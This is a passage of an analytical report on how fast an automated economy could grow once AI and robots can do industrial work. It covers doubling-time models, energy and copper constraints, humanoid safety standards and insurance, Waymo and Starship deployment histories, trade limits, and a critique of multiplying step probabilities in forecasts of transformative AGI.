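Today's economy grows much more slowly than automated factories could multiply, mainly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it makes and uses most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless without people to work in them, but robots would remove that limit. An automated economy growing as fast as possible would mostly make machinery, materials, energy and factories.

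Binder argues that people would want this much output, because giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. Countries might also build more to compete with one another.

People would want to consume some of the output. Binder calculates that if the economy reinvested half of it, output would double every 20 months. Binder expects most countries and companies to reinvest more than half, because those that didn't would fall behind.

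The robots and computer chips that replace workers would make up only a small part of output, so Binder finds that they could cost ten times as much without slowing growth significantly. This is a good answer to the worry that robots will be expensive, but a weaker answer to the worry that they will be scarce. A robot needs both reducers and advanced chips, even though these account for little of the economy's spending. Even a table with 402 industries groups many different products in the same row, so it can hide a shortage of one of them.

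Binder also assumes that factories keep using the methods of 2017, but without human workers. Binder considers this cautious, because companies designed those methods around people and their wages. A factory without people needs no canteen, car park or lighting, and it could use cheaper machines that need more attention, because robot labour would be cheap. Larger volumes would also lower costs. But some 2017 methods may be unsuitable for robots, and we can't tell from the tables how long replacing them would take.

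Binder leaves new science and superintelligence out of the calculation, though both would probably make growth faster. Binder also leaves out the rising cost of raw materials as companies use up the best deposits, and deals with it separately.

### Whether energy or materials would run out

Most minerals are plentiful enough for a far larger economy. Mining makes up about 1% of the output of Binder's automated economy, so if mining costs tripled, total costs would rise by about 2%. Metals also seem to be a small part of the problem because American mines other than oil and gas wells had $294 billion of capital in 2022, about a twentieth as much as manufacturers had, according to official data from CEIC.

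Copper is one of the harder materials to supply. Most of the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of equipment would take roughly as much copper as all past mining has produced. Ore today contains about 0.5% copper, compared with about 2% in 1900, so miners have to dig up and crush about four times as much rock for the same amount of metal. Manufacturers could replace much of the copper with aluminium, which is abundant. An aluminium cable is thicker than a copper one that carries the same current, but only about half as heavy.

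Oil would run short much sooner. Binder expects the cheap reserves to be gone once the economy has grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last longer, but burning them on that scale would do enormous damage to the climate. Without them, the economy would need solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants. Binder finds that, at today's costs, the output of such an economy would double in closer to two years than one.

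A calculation for solar panels alone shows why energy has this effect. Suppose a panel takes *P* years to generate as much energy as its manufacture used, and the economy spends a share *q* of its energy on making panels. The supply of solar energy then doubles every

$$T = \frac{P\ln 2}{q}$$

years. *P* is roughly one year for today's panels. To double every year, the economy would have to spend 69% of its energy on panels, which leaves little for mines, steelworks and robots. To double every two years, it would have to spend 35%. Thinner panels that lasted only a few years would take less energy to make, and a long life is worth less in an economy that will soon be many times larger.

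Binder gives the effects of consumption and clean energy separately, but a real economy would face both. If doubling takes two years with clean energy and full reinvestment, it would take about four years if people consumed half the output. Better production methods could shorten this. But "roughly every year" is best read as the rate for an economy that reinvests nearly all its output and burns fossil fuels.

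### The wait for the first doubling

When AI first becomes capable enough, none of these doubling times apply yet, because the existing economy still has to build the first automated factories.

A simple model gives an idea of how long this takes. Let *K* be the capital of the automated sector, which starts at zero and grows at the rate *g* by reinvesting its own output. Each year, the rest of the economy also invests a share *s* of its output *Y* in the automated sector. Then

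$$\frac{dK}{dt} = gK + sY, \qquad K(0) = 0.$$

If *Y* stays constant, the solution is

$$K(t) = \frac{sY}{g}\left(e^{gt} - 1\right).$$

Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the old economy. If each unit of yearly output takes *v* units of capital, that happens when *K* equals *vY*. Solving for the time gives

$$t = \frac{1}{g}\ln\left(1 + \frac{gv}{s}\right).$$

If *g* is 0.63 a year (a doubling time of 13 months), *v* is 3, and the economy invests a tenth of its output, the first doubling takes about 4.7 years. The next table shows the result for other assumptions.

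| Doubling time of the automated sector | 10% of output invested | 1% invested | 0.1% invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 months | 4.7 years | 8.3 years | 12 years |
| 2 years | 7 years | 13 years | 20 years |
| 3 years | 9 years | 18 years | 28 years |

Investing a hundredth as much makes the wait only two and a half to three times as long, because most of the growth comes from the automated sector itself. A country reluctant to invest could therefore delay the first doubling by several years without preventing it.

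Binder gets similar results from a more detailed model, in which a planner decides year by year what each of 71 industries should build. Total output takes several years to double. Electricity generation is one of the slower industries to grow because it is already large and needs a lot of capital. It doubles in about four years and again in another two. In the simple model, the second doubling of total output comes 1.7 years after the first.

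During those years, physical goods could become more expensive because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Binder thinks factories might even employ more people during the boom than before it.

In Binder's model, robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. This is more than the 5 to 10 million humanoids a year that Denain and Rivière consider plausible or ambitious three years after a surge in demand. The two estimates may be compatible, because Binder's robots include arms and self-driving excavators. But Binder may also be too optimistic about the early years. The model has 71 industries but no separate entry for reducers, so it can't show a shortage of them.

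### Why many economists expect modest growth

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports two much lower estimates of how much AI will raise annual productivity growth over the next decade. Daron Acemoglu expects an increase of less than 0.1 percentage points, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect 0.7 points. Binder complains that economists mostly reject the premise of human-level AI instead of asking what would follow from it. Binder says one Nobel laureate's widely cited analysis in effect assumed AI would stay at its 2023 abilities for ten years.

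That complaint doesn't apply to Jones and Tonetti, whose own model allows for full automation. They treat tasks as "weak links", meaning that a shortage of one limits the value of the rest. A simple version shows how strong the effect can be. Let *y*ᵢ be the output of task *i* compared with today, and *w*ᵢ the task's importance, with all the weights adding up to 1. One way to combine them is

$$Y = \left(\sum_i \frac{w_i}{y_i}\right)^{-1}.$$

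If machines raise the output of half the tasks tenfold and the other half stay the same, total output rises by only 82%. Even unlimited output from the first half could at most double the total.

Jones and Tonetti fit their model to American data from the past 70 years. They find that growth speeds up, but so slowly that output is only 4% higher in 2040, and 19% higher in 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration. Their results for the next 75 years are almost the same whether they assume that machines eventually do everything and growth becomes explosive, or that people keep a few tasks forever.

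Jones and Tonetti call the paper behind these numbers "very preliminary" and say its weakest part is the share of tasks already automated, which they estimated by asking ChatGPT.

The more important difference from Binder is the speed of automation. Jones and Tonetti assume that machines will go on taking over tasks roughly as they have since the 1950s, a period in which each machine needed its own inventors. Binder asks what would happen after AI and robots had taken over all the tasks in industry, so both could be right about their own question. Jones and Tonetti's numbers suit readers who doubt that robots will soon be able to do everything from mining to repairs, but readers who expect this within ten years have little reason to prefer them.

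Economists also commonly argue that rich countries can grow only as fast as they find new ideas. Binder replies that this holds for an economy that can't manufacture workers. An economy that can manufacture them can grow by making more of what it already has, just as a country with spare land and a growing population can add farms without inventing a new plough. But this kind of growth has a limit, just as the country eventually runs out of land.

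### Whether growth would keep speeding up

The calculations so far assume that the doubling time stays constant once growth is under way. Forethought expects it to shorten, because production costs fall as industries gain experience. If robots and the machines that make them cost half as much to build, their numbers would grow twice as fast.

Forethought collected estimates of how many times production has to double before costs halve.

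| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots, according to ARK Invest | 1 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| The whole economy | 3 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |

ARK Invest, an investment firm, doesn't publish the data behind its figure for robots. Forethought concludes that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. Three doublings correspond to an experience curve in which costs fall by about 21% with each doubling, close to the 20% that Todd uses for robot prices. But if costs fell by only 5% each time, the low end of the estimates Todd mentions, the number of robots would have to double more than 13 times before its growth rate doubled.

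Suppose, under this assumption, that the number of robots takes a year to double at first, and that the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. The total never passes six years, however many doublings there are, so the number of robots would grow without limit in that time. No physical process can do this, so the pattern has to break down at some point, but the formula can't be used to predict when.

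Forethought looks for a limit in the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun. A robot as efficient as a human body would use about 100 watts. If robots used 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, there could be

$$\frac{0.05 \times 2 \times 10^{17} \text{ W}}{100 \text{ W}} = 10^{14}$$

of them, or 100 trillion. That is a billion times as many humanoids as companies had made when Forethought wrote the note. By that point, according to Forethought's experience curves, the doubling time would have fallen to a few days on cautious assumptions and a few hours on middling ones. On the most aggressive assumptions it would be less than a second, which is absurd for a machine that has to be assembled from parts. The result is a good reason to distrust the method when it is stretched over a billionfold increase, including the answers that happen to look more reasonable.

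Binder's results also suggest that making robots and chips ten times cheaper would hardly speed up the economy, since making them ten times more expensive would hardly slow it. The cost of the power stations, steelworks and machine tools used to produce them matters more. Forethought accepts that one type of equipment with a slow experience curve could hold back everything else. Its table suggests that energy could be that type, since halving its cost may take as many as ten doublings of cumulative production.

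It seems plausible that the number of automated factories could double a few times, with some acceleration, because factories designed for robots should be faster to copy than factories designed for people, but there is no comparable evidence for another twenty doublings after that.

### How much animals reveal about the maximum speed

Forethought uses living things to estimate how fast machines could ever multiply. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are too simple to build an industrial economy. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double their numbers in days in ideal conditions. Rats, which are stronger and more capable, take about six weeks. Forethought concludes that robots might eventually double in days or weeks, perhaps with the help of nanotechnology (very small machines that build things from tiny components). Small things tend to be quicker to build, partly because they have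 more surface area relative to their volume, which lets them take in material faster.

The comparison with rats shows that nothing in physics prevents a complex machine with a brain from copying itself within weeks. It is much weaker evidence about factories, because rats grow from food that other organisms have already made, while factories would need smelted metal and etched chips. Animals also don't set an upper limit on speed, since evolution didn't select them only for fast reproduction and their bodies don't use steel or electric motors. Automated factories might therefore multiply faster than rats or much more slowly.

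Transport alone would make a doubling time of days very difficult for anything like today's industry. A ship takes about a month to carry copper from Chile to China. In an economy that doubled every week, demand for copper would grow about 16-fold while the ship was at sea. The mines, smelters and factories would have to stand almost next to one another, but few places have every ore they would need.

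## Checking what could delay or block deployment

The sixth condition is that governments allow autonomous robots and customers adopt them. Even a robot that works well and pays for itself needs a safety assessment, an insurer, a buyer who can afford to install it and neighbours who will tolerate it.

### Why balancing robots are hard to certify

When someone gets too close to a fixed factory arm, a safety system can cut the power and the arm stops. A two-legged robot falls over if its power is cut, possibly onto the person. It has to keep its motors and balance software running in an emergency, so that software becomes part of the safety system.

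Older standards don't deal with this. ISO members proposing a new one explained that the standard for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, the one for driverless trucks excludes machines that balance, and the one for service robots doesn't apply to industrial sites. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, would cover balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public. ISO still lists it as a committee draft and plans a second part on installing such robots safely.

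Agility's earlier Digit robots had to work behind barriers, but the new Digit 5 stops or sits down when it detects people nearby, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Sitting down reduces how far the robot can fall. Humanoids with legs are still less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar robots on wheels, according to the same article.

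A high success rate doesn't show that a robot is safe to deploy. In Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), Daniele Pucci, who runs a humanoid robot maker, distinguishes between being clever on average and being safe in the worst case. A robot that handles 99.9% of boxes correctly may still do something dangerous when a child runs in front of it.

### The rules at the end of 2026

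The standards that apply to a robot depend more on its use than on its shape. The same humanoid can fall under different standards on a production line and in a shop, as Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) points out.

| Rule | Status | What it requires near people |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, industrial robots | New edition published in 2025 | Safe design and protective measures, but only where the public has no access |
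| ISO 25785-1, robots that balance | Committee draft | Safety requirements for industrial sites |
| ISO 13482, service robots | New edition in final approval in September | Safety requirements for robots outside industry |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Makers must assess and reduce risks; an outside body must check self-evolving machine learning that performs a safety function |
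| EU AI Act | Passed in 2024; the EU has since changed its timetable | For high-risk AI, logs, human oversight and resistance to errors and attacks |
| US standard R15.08, mobile robots | Third part published in 2026 | Duties for makers, installers and users |
| China's framework for humanoid standards | Published in 2026 | A plan for standards, including some on safety and ethics |

The EU will start enforcing its new machinery law before the matching standards exist. EU law presumes that a machine is safe if it follows an officially recognised standard. Without such a standard, a company can still sell its robot but has to justify each safety decision itself, which takes time and favours large manufacturers.

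The United States relies mostly on voluntary standards and employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of serious known hazards. The newest part of R15.08 covers what users must do on their own sites, according to ANSI, which oversees American standards. Agility's chief executive has asked policymakers to keep robot standards voluntary and led by industry, a policy that would also benefit Agility.

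China has put more emphasis on production. In 2023 its government set a goal of mass-producing humanoids by 2025. Its companies have met that goal if several thousand a year counts as mass production.

Performance standards for robots are also emerging. iXBT's *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026) describes an international standard for testing legged robots on stairs, slopes and obstacles. Doing well on these tests doesn't prove that a robot is safe to stand next to.

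### Liability and insurance

From 9 December 2026, new EU rules make manufacturers liable for defects in software, including AI, even if they weren't negligent. In the United States, an injured worker usually claims compensation through the employer's insurance, and can often sue the robot's maker as well.

Insurers set prices from past claims, and humanoids have hardly any. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours. Even if nobody had been seriously hurt in that time, the true rate could be as high as one serious injury every 22,000 hours, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million robots working 20 hours a day would cause more than 300,000 serious injuries a year. The real figure is probably far lower, but Agility's record can't show that, especially since the robots worked behind barriers.

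Collecting better evidence could take years. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) reports that several companies plan to move humanoids out from behind barriers within 18 months. Erikk Cass of iMerit, which sells data services to AI developers, thinks humanoid makers' systems for learning from failures are about a decade behind those of self-driving car companies.

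Hacking is another risk for insurers because one security flaw could affect a whole fleet at once. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most were about physical safety and fewer were about cybersecurity or standards.

### From one robot to a fleet

Barriers make large fleets impractical. Agility's chief business officer describes enclosures of 10 by 20, presumably in feet, for each robot. At that size, enclosures for 150 robots would take up 30,000 square feet, not including space for the goods.

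Pilots also take time to lead to regular commercial use. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) reports that the logistics company GXO first tried Agility's Digit robot in late 2023 and signed a multi-year contract in June 2024. By September 2026, Agility was working in nine customer facilities.

GXO pays for Agility's Digit robots as a service instead of buying them, so Agility or its lenders must pay for the robots first. Agility had $1.8 million in revenue and a $140 million operating loss in 2025. It has since reported about $300 million in orders, and raised about $465 million when it went public in November. A million robots at $30,000 each would cost $30 billion. Large technology companies could afford that, but borrowing it would require lenders who trusted the robots to last.

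### Two services that worked long before they spread

Waymo's robotaxis and Starship's delivery robots are the best guides to how long deployment takes, because both do useful work among the public without a driver.

| | Waymo | Starship |
|---|---|---|
| Development began | 2009 | 2014 |
| Working public service | Driverless rides around Phoenix, October 2020 | Grocery deliveries in Milton Keynes, 2018 |
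| Fleet in 2025 | About 1,500 in May | Over 2,700 in October |
| Fleet in 2026 | About 4,000 in October | Over 3,000 in spring |
| Target | 20,000 by the end of 2027 | Over 12,000 by 2027 |

Waymo's fleet has recently doubled about once a year. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports a target that would require the fleet to double every six months. Waymo has borrowed $5 billion, partly to pay for this expansion. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that the company also wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, which would require doubling the fleet in ten weeks.

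Software reliability and regulatory approval both delayed Waymo. Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long reaching 99.99% would take. California let Waymo charge for driverless rides in San Francisco in August 2023, but did not approve an expansion to 18 counties until August 2026.

An accident can also end one company's service without stopping the rest of the industry. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the service a year later. Waymo kept its permits and continued to grow.

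Waymo's growth now seems to depend partly on demand. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but gave 3% fewer rides. Nearly 48% of the miles had no passenger. Preparation for new areas and a break of more than two months in freeway driving may explain some of this.

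Waymo's cars still needed remote help about once every 200 miles, a rate that did not improve between the two quarters. If the rate stays the same, a fleet five times as large will need about five times as much help. But collisions fell to 6 per million miles, the lowest rate in seven quarters.

Starship had fewer technical problems, but its business was harder. It agreed terms with each local council before launching in Britain, according to the Science Museum Group's *Starship Technologies Self-Driving Delivery Robot*. Eight years later, new laws may let it operate nationwide, Hunt (2026) reports in *Starship Technologies May Expand Milton Keynes Delivery Robot Service Nationwide*.

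Starship Technologies' robots are also thinly spread. The company's *Autonomous Delivery Moves into the Mainstream* reports more than 3,000 robots in about 300 locations, or about ten in each. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) counts 15 metropolitan areas for Waymo, which has about 270 cars for each. A technician and a stock of spare parts cost much more per robot when they serve only ten cheap machines, so companies will tend to set up repair networks where many robots work close together.

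Popularity wasn't enough to keep Starship Technologies' delivery robots on American campuses. A company survey found 97% approval there (Robotics 24/7, *Starship Technologies survey reports robots have 97% approval rating*). But in June 2026 the company announced that it would leave the campuses, where about 1,200 of its robots worked, to concentrate on groceries and hot food in cities (Starship Technologies, 2026). The new business may be better. Starship says its robots make about a fifth of grocery deliveries in Finland and that its cost per delivery is close to £1 (Stenlund, 2026, *Robot med sex hjul levererar pizza billigare än människor*).

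Gagadget reported that residents of Sheffield damaged Starship's robots and that some feared for their privacy and jobs. The service stopped after about five months. Starship told iXBT that the trial had ended as planned.

Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a humanoid prototype with all the necessary abilities and 100 million or more cost-effective robots. Waymo's recent growth fits this range, because going from 4,000 machines to 100 million would take almost 15 years at one doubling a year. Binder thinks AGI workers will spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars. This comparison suits office software better than robots, because robots have to be built in factories and certified by engineers.

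### Trade and security limits

Chinese companies make about 95% of the world's humanoid robots, and China has 90% of the capacity to make permanent magnets for motors, according to a McKinsey figure that Le Fil Robotique cites. In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for several rare-earth elements and magnets containing them. That month, Elon Musk said the restrictions had affected production of Tesla's Optimus robot.

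The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. China Daily reports that an AgiBot executive called the supply of chips and other core materials a major challenge, but didn't say whether export controls were the cause. Governments can restrict AI models too. Binder notes that the US government temporarily put export controls on Claude Fable 5 within days of its release.

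In December 2025, the US communications regulator stopped approving most new foreign-made drones for security reasons. The US could adopt a similar rule for humanoid robots, which would cut American customers off from nearly all current suppliers.

Such limits usually lead countries to build their own supply chains, which is slow and makes robots more expensive. If the world market split into two equal halves, each half would have made half as many robots, putting it one doubling behind on the experience curve. With costs falling 20% per doubling, its robots would cost 25% more. At recent growth rates, each half would make up that doubling within a year, so a split matters less than a sudden loss of magnets or chips.

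### Workers and proposals to pause AI

Workers have the most power to resist robots where they are organised and hard to replace. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024. Their contract, which lasts until 2030, keeps a ban on fully automated equipment. Agreements like this can delay robots in one industry for years. But they mainly protect existing workplaces, and a company can still build an automated factory where no union has members.

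Proposals to pause AI would act on the first condition instead. In March 2023, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The leading companies did not pause. The institute's October 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

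A ban like that could postpone self-sufficient AI for as long as it lasted, but would have little effect on robots that use simpler models to fold laundry or load machines. Companies could keep improving robot bodies and building factories. If the ban ended after ten years, advanced AI would have far more robots to control than it would today, and the industrial explosion could start faster.

### Whether some country will always say yes

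Binder accepts that regulation will slow deployment but thinks deployment would be very hard to stop. An American state that banned robots would see its neighbours get rich, and a country that gave them up would fall behind its rivals. Even if the United States and China both agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the technology, and Binder concludes that "someone would say yes".

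Local resistance has limited where delivery robots operate. MarketScale's *Food-Delivery Robots are Leaving San Francisco After Strict Regulations* reports that Starship left the city after complaints and strict rules, and looked for places more open to its robots. וולמן (2026), in *שליחות קטלנית 2026*, reports that Toronto has removed delivery robots from its pavements, but that they are popular in China, Japan and South Korea.

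However, robots have to be near the people they serve to deliver lunch, cut hair or care for patients overnight, whereas people can import cars that robots built abroad. One permissive country could therefore be enough for automated factories, but robots would need permission almost everywhere to do most of the world's physical jobs.

A ban may also be easier to coordinate than Binder suggests, at least at first. TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, one Dutch company makes all the machines that print their finest circuits, and China makes most of the magnets. A few governments could block these supplies, although Binder says an automated economy could be built almost anywhere. A country that defied them would have to use human workers to make its own chips, machines and magnets before it had many robots. Large factories and power stations are hard to hide, and the first doubling of output would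 probably take several years, so other countries would have time to respond.

Nuclear weapons are a mixed precedent. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but treaties and pressure held most countries back, and only nine have them today. With robots, though, one country might be enough to start an industrial explosion. Robots would also make their owners rich, which nuclear weapons don't, so countries would be more tempted to break an agreement. An agreement would probably last only if the governments that controlled the key supplies feared advanced AI more than they feared each other.

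Weak demand could delay deployment even if no law restricts it. An AgiBot executive told China Daily that the main obstacle to wide adoption is finding uses that make commercial sense, not manufacturing capacity. This is strong evidence about sales in the next few years, but weaker evidence about Binder's scenario, in which robots can do almost any industrial job cheaply, because such robots would have far more uses than today's.

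Binder calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable when asking whether automated industry will ever exist, but not when forecasting whether it will exist by a fixed date. If robots would otherwise run most factories by 2038, a five-year delay would make a forecast that they will do so by 2040 wrong.

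## Combining the conditions into one probability

A forecast with a date needs a single probability, and the obvious way to get one is to estimate the probability of each condition and multiply the estimates. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023) did this for a closely related question in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. Progress in AI has since made some of their assumptions out of date, but their forecast is still a good way to learn the method, and replies to it, including a long one from Christiano, explain how the method can go wrong.

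### Ten steps to 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer has a doctorate in bioinformatics, and Sanders is a physicist by training who works at OpenAI. They entered the paper in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They define "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, including physical work, which requires robots. They listed ten steps needed to reach it and estimated the chance of each happening by 2043, given that the earlier ones had happened.

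| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, quality robots, invented and scaled up | 60% | 2.3% |
| Massive growth in chip and power production | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
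| No derailment by AI-caused delay, such as AI warning people to slow down | 90% | 0.67% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% | 0.40% |

For the robot step, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that a robot body would last 20,000 hours and could cost $10 an hour, or about $200,000 in total. They estimated that industry would have to make about 40 million a year. At 2,000 hours per job, that output would eventually provide enough robots to do 400 million full-time jobs. They gave industry a 60% chance of inventing such robots and making enough of them.

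They estimated a 41% chance of transformative AGI by 2100, and Sanders guessed about 3% by 2053. They therefore considered it possible but expected it to take longer than 20 years.

### Which steps look different now

The three software steps account for most of the low total, and their estimates now look the least accurate. In 2023 Sanders thought it was clear that nobody had the algorithms for AGI. AGI still doesn't exist, but several forecasters now expect AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years.

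The 16% for running costs came from a comparison with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second, and that an early AGI might need from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁵. Christiano objected that self-driving cars used only about 10¹⁴ calculations a second. If driving takes a tenth of a brain, the same comparison implies that a car would need at least 100,000 times as much computing as those cars used.

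Sanders replied that the cars were still much worse than people in unusual situations, such as when a firefighter waves traffic past a burning car. He also said in advance that cars quickly learning to drive in every country would be strong evidence that AGI was closer than he thought. Robotaxis that were common across the United States by 2030 but rare elsewhere would fit what he already expected. Waymo has about 4,000 cars in 15 metropolitan areas, which is still closer to the second case.

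Costs have become easier to judge directly. Language models that control robots now cost more than $200 an hour to run. If that fell by a factor of three each year, as Todd assumes, it would reach $25 in about two years. These models still fail at most of the hardest tasks, and a model that succeeded might need more computing, but a 16% chance of meeting the cost condition by 2043 looks much too low.

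The evidence on learning speed is mixed. Sanders argued that AI can play millions of games of Go in a simulator but can't learn to teach swimming by practising on huge numbers of children. He suggested AI might master AI research first and then transfer that ability to other work. METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate suggests AI has started to do AI research. Transfer to physical work is less advanced, since developers still record hours of demonstrations for a difficult task.

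The $200,000 price for robots now looks generous, because the average humanoid already costs less than $30,000, though it can't yet replace a worker. Denain and Rivière's range for 2030 is 5 to 10 million robots a year. Production would have to double twice from the top of that range to reach 40 million a year, so 2043 leaves plenty of time. Durability is more doubtful. A robot that lasts 20,000 hours could work 20 hours a day for almost three years, but many robot hands last only weeks or months.

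Regulation may be the step that has become harder, given how many people now want to slow AI down.

Raising the probability of each of the three software steps to 90% and leaving the other seven unchanged increases the combined probability from 0.4% to 7.6%. This 19-fold increase from changing three inputs is a good reason not to treat the original figure as precise.

### Imagining that the earlier steps succeeded

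The combined probability is the product of the conditional probabilities, but the later ones are hard to estimate. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each, or at most a 2% chance overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75%, according to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*.

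A low estimate in advance may have been reasonable. Silver probably erred in his estimates for the later stages, because a candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than he seemed at the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. Even people who know to take earlier successes into account tend to adjust too little when they only imagine those successes, according to a passage quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*.

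Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew the rule. In giving chips and power a 46% probability, they assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip plants and power stations far faster, and they say the figure would otherwise have been much lower. They also assumed that such a world would face more regulation, a higher risk of war and more danger from engineered pandemics.

One commenter objected that the war estimate depended heavily on Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips today. Taiwan would probably matter much less if chip production had already grown massively, as an earlier step requires. Sanders called this "a great criticism" and accepted that the estimate might be tied too closely to present conditions.

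Each later estimate should also include help from AI. Christiano thinks automated research would bring AGI much closer, and that this is one of the most important considerations in the forecast. Sanders agreed that AGI would speed up the later steps, but not that it could help build the chips needed to train it. He also doubted that partial automation would change much. If AI did half the work of OpenAI's staff, who numbered about 400 at the time, the company would have the equivalent of 800 people but would still be short of chips for experiments.

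METR's estimate for Anthropic counts against Sanders's argument here, because AI seems to have greatly accelerated research before reaching AGI. His argument is stronger for robots, because even if AI helps design a better reducer, someone still has to build the machine tools that cut it.

### Steps that can make up for one another

Even if the conditional probabilities are correct, multiplying them gives too low an estimate when the outcome can happen without some of the steps. Christiano compared the ten-step method to estimating the chance that the sum of five normally distributed numbers is above average by calculating the chance that all five are above their own averages. That gives about 3%, but the true chance is 50%, because high numbers can make up for low ones.

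Christiano later accepted that part of this criticism was unfair, since the paper allows for AI far more efficient than a brain, but the comparison suits robots well. In his view, very powerful AI could use existing robot bodies, human-level AI could manage with humanoids that cost millions of dollars each, and weak AI would need bodies far better than a human's. A forecaster therefore needs to specify how good the AI is before "cheap, quality robots" has a fixed meaning.

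Sanders replied that today's robot bodies couldn't do most human jobs even with human-level AGI, because they wear out, need frequent maintenance and lack good sensors. As evidence, he noted that remote-controlled robots are rare even though many people would operate one for very low pay. Christiano agreed about human-level AI but said he had meant more capable AI. A forecaster can avoid much of this problem by judging control and hardware together, because better control lets a less durable body make a profit, as the payback calculations for a $30,000 robot showed.

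The effect of a setback also depends on when AI would otherwise arrive. A war that delays AI by five years would make it miss the 2043 deadline if it had been due in 2041, but not if it had been due in 2035. Sanders explained that the 70% for war was the chance that no war would push AGI past 2043, not the chance of peace, and that he expected little time to spare. Someone who expects AI sooner should therefore raise the later figures too. The 7.6% calculated above leaves them unchanged, so it is probably too low.

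The commenter who raised the point about Taiwan also noticed that the list had five events that could derail progress but none that could speed it up. The commenter suggested an international AI race, scientific breakthroughs from expensive superintelligent AI, and an investment boom. Giving each a 5% chance of putting the world on track raises the total probability from 0.4% to about 14%, and giving each just 1% raises it to about 3%. The commenter admitted that a world decades behind schedule would be hard to rescue. Sanders said that including such events was "very reasonable" and led to much higher numbers.

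### Why the length of the list matters

Multiplying the probabilities of ten steps gives 35% if each step is 90% likely and 0.4% if each is 58% likely. People are often reluctant to call anything 99% likely, so each extra step tends to lower the total whether or not it is a real obstacle. One critic pointed out that the list could also have included the collapse of American democracy and AI hacking the power grid.

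Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accepted that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but replied that their steps were broad enough not to assume any particular kind of AI. They invited critics to put in their own numbers and predicted that few would get above 10%. This is a fair challenge to someone who disagrees with the 16%, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks the list itself is wrong, because it keeps all ten steps.

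Breaking a forecast into stages can work well. Businesses do it to estimate how many people who see an advertisement will buy something, and they can measure each stage on thousands of customers. Forecasters can't measure the stages of building AGI this way because they don't have thousands of attempts to observe.

Listing many alternative routes can cause the opposite error, an overestimate, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* explains. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. If the correct estimate for each route was 3%, the combined chance should have been 26%.

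### Steps that share a cause

Three independent steps with a 50% chance each all succeed 12.5% of the time. Now suppose they share a cause, such as very capable AI, which itself has a 50% chance. If it is present, each step has a 90% chance, and if it is absent, each has a 10% chance. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all three succeed is

$$0.5 \times 0.9^3 + 0.5 \times 0.1^3 = 0.365,$$

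or about 36%, almost three times as high.

Multiplying step by step gives the same answer if the forecaster updates properly. Success at one step raises the chance that the shared cause is present from 50% to 90%, which makes the next step 82% likely. After two successes the cause is almost certainly present, and the last step is 89% likely. The product of 50%, 82% and 89% is again about 36%. A forecaster who left the later steps at 50% would make the mistake that Yudkowsky attributes to Silver.

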